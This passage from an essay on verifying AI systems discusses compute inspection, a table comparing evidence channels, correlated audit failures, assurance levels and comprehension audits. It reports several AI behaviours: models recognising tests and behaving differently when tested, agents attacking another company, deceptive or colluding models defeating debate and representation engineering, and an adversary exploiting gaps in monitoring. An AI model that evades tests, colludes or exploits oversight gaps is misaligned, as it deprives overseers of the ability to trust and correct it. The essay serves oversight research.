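Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors turn off a data centre's power when they cannot tell what it is doing. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what they are computing, and it works no matter how capable the AI is, as long as no copy is running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can now design a verification system that would withstand superintelligent AI, and they expect that states would need new methods by the time such AI exists.

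### From computing to behaviour

If all six layers worked, inspectors would know how many chips each country had, what those chips had done, and that they were testing the model actually in use. They would still have to work out what the model might do. The layers add little here, because they could all deliver the same weak test to the same model. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass every time.

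Baker and colleagues acknowledge that complying with a technical rule may not achieve the rule's purpose. Inspectors could confirm that a model scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but someone else has to show that models below the limit are safe. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that model testing is too immature to verify many important properties, even with secure equipment.

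The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difference. If a treaty had required OpenAI to declare its work that month, the company could truthfully have reported a cybersecurity test. Power readings might have matched the declaration while the agents were attacking another company. Network taps could have recorded the agents' messages, but somebody would still have had to recognise what the messages meant.

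A treaty can partly avoid the need to predict behaviour by banning training runs above a certain size. Inspectors would then only need to measure how much computing each run uses. But size is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. The ban would also stop some harmless projects.

Scher and Thiergart consider a more ambitious treaty that would require developers to follow an approved safety case, a structured argument that their system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some safety cases rely on controls around the model that inspectors could check, such as keeping its weights in a few secure buildings and screening every answer with a filter. Others claim that the model will behave well even when it could do serious harm. Inspectors could confirm that the developer trained and tested such a model as promised,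 but they would have no comparable way to confirm that it will behave well.

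## Can partial channels add up to a complete one?

An inspector who can account for every chip in a data centre doesn't know how the model trained there will behave. An auditor who has read every answer the model gave may not know which version gave them. These sources of evidence leave out different things, so an auditor might cover everything by combining them. Ortulanu, who sketched three partial channels, left open how to combine them.

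We can start by listing what an audit has to find out and marking what each channel contributes. "Settled" here means settled if the channel's own trusted base is sound.

| Channel | What ran | What it produced | What followed in the world | How it will behave in untested situations | Whether the standard was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Untouched. A proof about a program does not show that anyone ran it. | Partly settled. It covers answers that people can state formally. | Untouched. Proofs are about symbols. | Partly settled. It can cover every input, but only for formal properties of software that people can analyse. | Untouched. The checker accepts whatever specification it gets. |
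| Attested records | Settled. The hardware signs a statement of which code ran. | Settled for whatever the record covers. | Untouched. The record ends at the system's output. | Untouched. It describes the past. | Untouched. It preserves mistakes faithfully. |
| Physical outcomes | Untouched. Many different systems could have led to the same result. | Partly settled. A bank statement shows a payment but not the reason for it. | Settled where a measurement arrives in time and the system cannot alter it. | Partly settled. A long record supports predictions about similar cases. | Partly settled. Harm can expose a bad standard, but only afterwards. |
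| Human review | Untouched. People depend on the records. | Partly settled. People can read a sample. | Partly settled. A clerk may remember the delivery. | Untouched. People can only guess from past behaviour. | Partly settled. People can correct the standard, but they also make mistakes. |
| AI auditors of other origin | Untouched. They depend on the records too. | Partly settled. They can read everything, but share many errors with other models. | Untouched. They read reports of events. | Partly settled. They can try thousands of new cases, but the system may recognise a test. | Partly settled. They can point out omissions, but someone has to judge them. |
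| Inspection of computing | Partly settled. It shows how much computing took place and roughly what kind. | Untouched. Power readings do not reveal the output. | Untouched. It stops at the data centre. | Untouched. Two models of the same size can behave differently. | Untouched. It can only apply the limit that a treaty sets. |

Some of these channels combine well. For the invoice agent, an attested log shows that the approved version passed a £450 payment, the bank statement shows that the money left, and the supplier can say whether it arrived. No single source could establish all three facts, and a forger would have to defeat the hardware attestation and deceive both the bank and the supplier.

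No channel settles how a system will behave in untested situations, and the partial evidence helps least with the most capable systems. Proofs can cover the payment software but not the language model that uses it. A track record is a poor guide to circumstances unlike those in it. An AI auditor can try new cases, but Opus 4.8 could often tell a test from real work, so its behavior in tests may not show how it would behave otherwise. Better hardware, more inspectors and a second bank statement would not change this.

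### When do checks back each other up?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) has a similar table, which sets seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The three cheapest methods all train a model on feedback from people or other models. They share five weaknesses, so using all three adds little protection over using one.

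Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, look complementary because only one of the seven conditions makes both fail. In debate, models argue against each other before a judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Both fail when a model behaves well in training but dangerously in situations unlike its training. Six of the seven methods fail under that condition, which is much the same gap as the one in the column on untested situations.

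Even this pairing is weaker than it looks, because the conditions that defeat each method can occur together. A deceptive model might defeat representation engineering, and colluding models might defeat debate, so a group of deceptive models that colluded could defeat both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

A shared gap limits audit checks in the same way. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults. If they do so independently, 0.1% of faults get past all three. Now suppose that 2% of all faults lie where none of the checks looks. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 8.2% of the faults it could have seen, and the share that escapes is:

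0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

A fourth check of the same kind would reduce this only to 2.00%, but a crude check that looked only in the neglected area and caught half the faults there would reduce it to about 1.05%.

Extra checks can even make matters worse. Suppose 1,000 payments pass a first check and ten of them, or 1%, are fraudulent. A second check misses the same ten and wrongly stops 100 good payments. Of the 900 that remain, 1.1% are fraudulent. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that because their model ignores false alarms, it will always make more auditing look better. A check that flags everything never misses anything, so they want auditors who have measured their performance to publish their false-alarm rate along with the faults they can detect.

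Channels that answer different questions cannot replace one another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes arguments in which every layer must hold from arguments in which several barriers back each other up. A complete audit needs a correct answer to every question, because knowing exactly what ran does not make up for being wrong about what followed. If an auditor is 95% sure of each of five answers, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that calculated confidence in a realistic safety case can fall towards zero. It suggests exploring the use of several different arguments to support a single claim, which would give each answer a backup.

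### Where would an adversary attack?

The 2% figure assumes that faults occur at random. Someone who knows which places go unchecked can put every fault there, and none will be caught. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore take the lowest of their three grades. In their model, averaging the grades overstated the protection against a well-chosen attack in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for taking the lowest.

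An adversary can also exploit gaps between channels. An enclave may attest one version of a model while an AI auditor tests another, and both reports will be correct. To catch this, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare the statistical behaviour of the tested and deployed models, starting at their second level of assurance. At the highest level, specialists would attack the verification tools themselves, and auditors would make unannounced inspections and take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. The surprise inspections make it harder to plan around a known gap, but they help less if an AI system has found a gap that its auditors don't know about.

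### Who puts the evidence together?

If the log shows a delivery and the clerk remembers none, someone has to decide which to believe, and that decision also depends on a substrate. Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems gather evidence and suggest hypotheses, but they require a named person, who has the authority to withhold the audit opinion, to sign it. Signing makes that person accountable without making their judgement independent, as with the invoice auditor, who signed off in person after reading a summary that a model had written.

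Calculation cannot replace this judgement entirely. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, researchers have questioned how robust the usual methods of calculating confidence are, and someone still has to choose how much evidence is enough. The paper also reports that language models can improve the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. But if an AI helps experts weigh the evidence about a related AI, an error that both AIs share could enter at this last step, after all the evidence has been collected.

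An auditor can reduce the need for judgement by fixing rules in advance. For example, the company could hold any payment if the log, the bank's record and the supplier's record of it don't match. A short program can apply that rule, and anyone can inspect the program. But nobody has a comparable rule for deciding whether a model is safe given a worrying transcript, a good test score and a reassuring interview.

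### How does an independent check become dependent?

Separate channels may not stay separate. Developers may train their next model on a published audit report, which describes the auditors' methods and what they missed. METR's report, for instance, describes searches that failed to find falsified transcripts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests, partly so that nobody can train a model to pass them. But outsiders cannot judge the quality of methods that auditors keep secret.

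Reviewers can also become dependent on AI or fall behind it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looks for signs of this in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. It compares proposed code changes from early 2024, before AI agents were common, with changes from late 2025 to June 2026. In both periods, a second person formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for these changes, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

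Over the same period, the amount of code a typical regular contributor produced rose by 183%. Reviewers who wrote as many comments as before would show a similar fall, so they may be overwhelmed rather than careless. Some discussion may also have moved elsewhere, and open-source projects may differ from AI companies. Still, each line seems to get less attention, even though the record shows that a person reviewed the change. This is close to what Ortulanu calls proxy displacement.

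AI companies are also handing some of the reviewing to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and that a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes first. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is a gain, since people had missed those bugs. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote the buggy code, and the reviewer may do less well on code written by its own model family.

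The systems under audit also change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a system revises the process by which it improves, earlier verification may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that specify the model version and safety settings they cover and become invalid when these change. The same rule could apply to an auditor's independence grade, which should lapse if the auditor switches to a model from the same family as the developer's.

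### Does an audit have to be complete?

Some people worry that partial verification gives false comfort. Once a system is certified, regulators relax and customers stop asking questions, and few of them will read what the certificate didn't cover. AAA ratings had the same effect on investors. Tegmark and Omohundro come close to demanding complete verification when they call proof the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI. The argument is strongest for systems that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because a single fault in the unverified part would be enough to cause one.

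But the demand cannot be fully met, since even a proof depends on a specification that someone chose. Auditors can reduce false comfort by concluding no more than their evidence supports. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest level, for example, an auditor might report only that three weeks of testing through ordinary access found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Rejecting such audits would leave people with only the developer's word. Careful wording helps only if readers notice it, though, and a simple label such as "level 1" makes it easy to skip.

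Brundage and colleagues accept gaps and match the effort to the stakes. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, show why.

| Assurance level | Estimated cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | $1 million or more | Negligence and selective reporting of results | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
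| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or hardware supply |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden projects | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Spending millions to audit a system that can only make minor mistakes, such as sending a late invoice, would make little sense. But people often learn the stakes from the audit, so a developer that underestimates them may also choose too low an audit level. When the stakes are highest, the right level may not exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027, and only with significant investment.

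Setting the thresholds is also hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimum grades for low-risk, high-risk and safety-critical uses. In their model, an audit that just meets the safety-critical minimum catches 50.9% of the agent's missed faults in the worst case. An outside firm with unrelated tools and hardware-backed records catches 77.3%, but does not meet that minimum because the audited company pays it. Ghanem and Al-Bander call these thresholds placeholders until someone measures how real audits perform.

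Others would limit what people build to what they can check. This avoids having to guess the stakes, and it gives developers a reason to invest in verification, because better checks would let them build more. Delay postpones benefits such as medical treatments, but people can end a delay, whereas they may not be able to regain control of an AI system. Deciding where to set the limit is difficult. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define a good limit for automated AI research. One thought that a more concrete limit would have less to do with the danger that motivated it.

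### Must the checks come before AI does most AI research?

This dispute becomes more urgent when AI systems build other AI systems, because an unnoticed fault can carry over to their successors. By some measures, the deadline for settling it has already passed. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the company's research and development work. It led 26%, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

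*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that self-improvement will soon stall because sufficiently good evaluation cannot expand fast enough. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes self-improvement as "only as real as its verification" and people as the last resort for judging open-ended research. If so, development might slow by itself when checking falls behind. But a developer can confirm that a new model writes faster code without knowing how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Progress may therefore slow on abilities that are hard to measure while measurable ones keep improving.

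Bodkin and colleagues propose short-notice audits that would deliberately hold up releases when a team doesn't understand its own research. Auditors would pick a piece of research and question the responsible team for perhaps 90 minutes, without letting AI supply the answers. At least one person would have to understand each important part. If the team failed, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

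If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would take 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective.

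The proposal would help keep human review from becoming a formality, but it does almost nothing to fill the hardest column. Bodkin and colleagues do not require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. A team could therefore pass while knowing little about what its model would do in a new situation. Requiring such explanations would stop nearly all work on large models, which some supporters of limits might accept.

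Dean Ball takes a different view in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, 2026). He believes automated AI research has begun, but doubts that officials could now write standards that would make it safer. He would let companies set their own safety policies and have private auditors, under public oversight, check that they follow them. He notes that California and New York require companies to disclose such policies but have no mechanism for checking compliance. His approach is practical, and it could start before anyone agrees on a limit. But the audits would show only whether a company follows its policy, and the policy itself could be poor.

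The main objection to a limit is competition. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but the systems needed to verify this do not exist. It argues that if one company paused alone, this would mostly change who is in the lead. Competition is a serious problem for a general pause but less so for comprehension audits, which a company could begin without waiting for its rivals.

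*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states rely on deterrence instead of agreed limits. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and that threat might discourage anyone from trying. This requires less trust than a treaty, but states would still have to find the project and judge whether it was dangerous. If they mistook a harmless project for a dangerous one, they could start the conflict they were trying to prevent.
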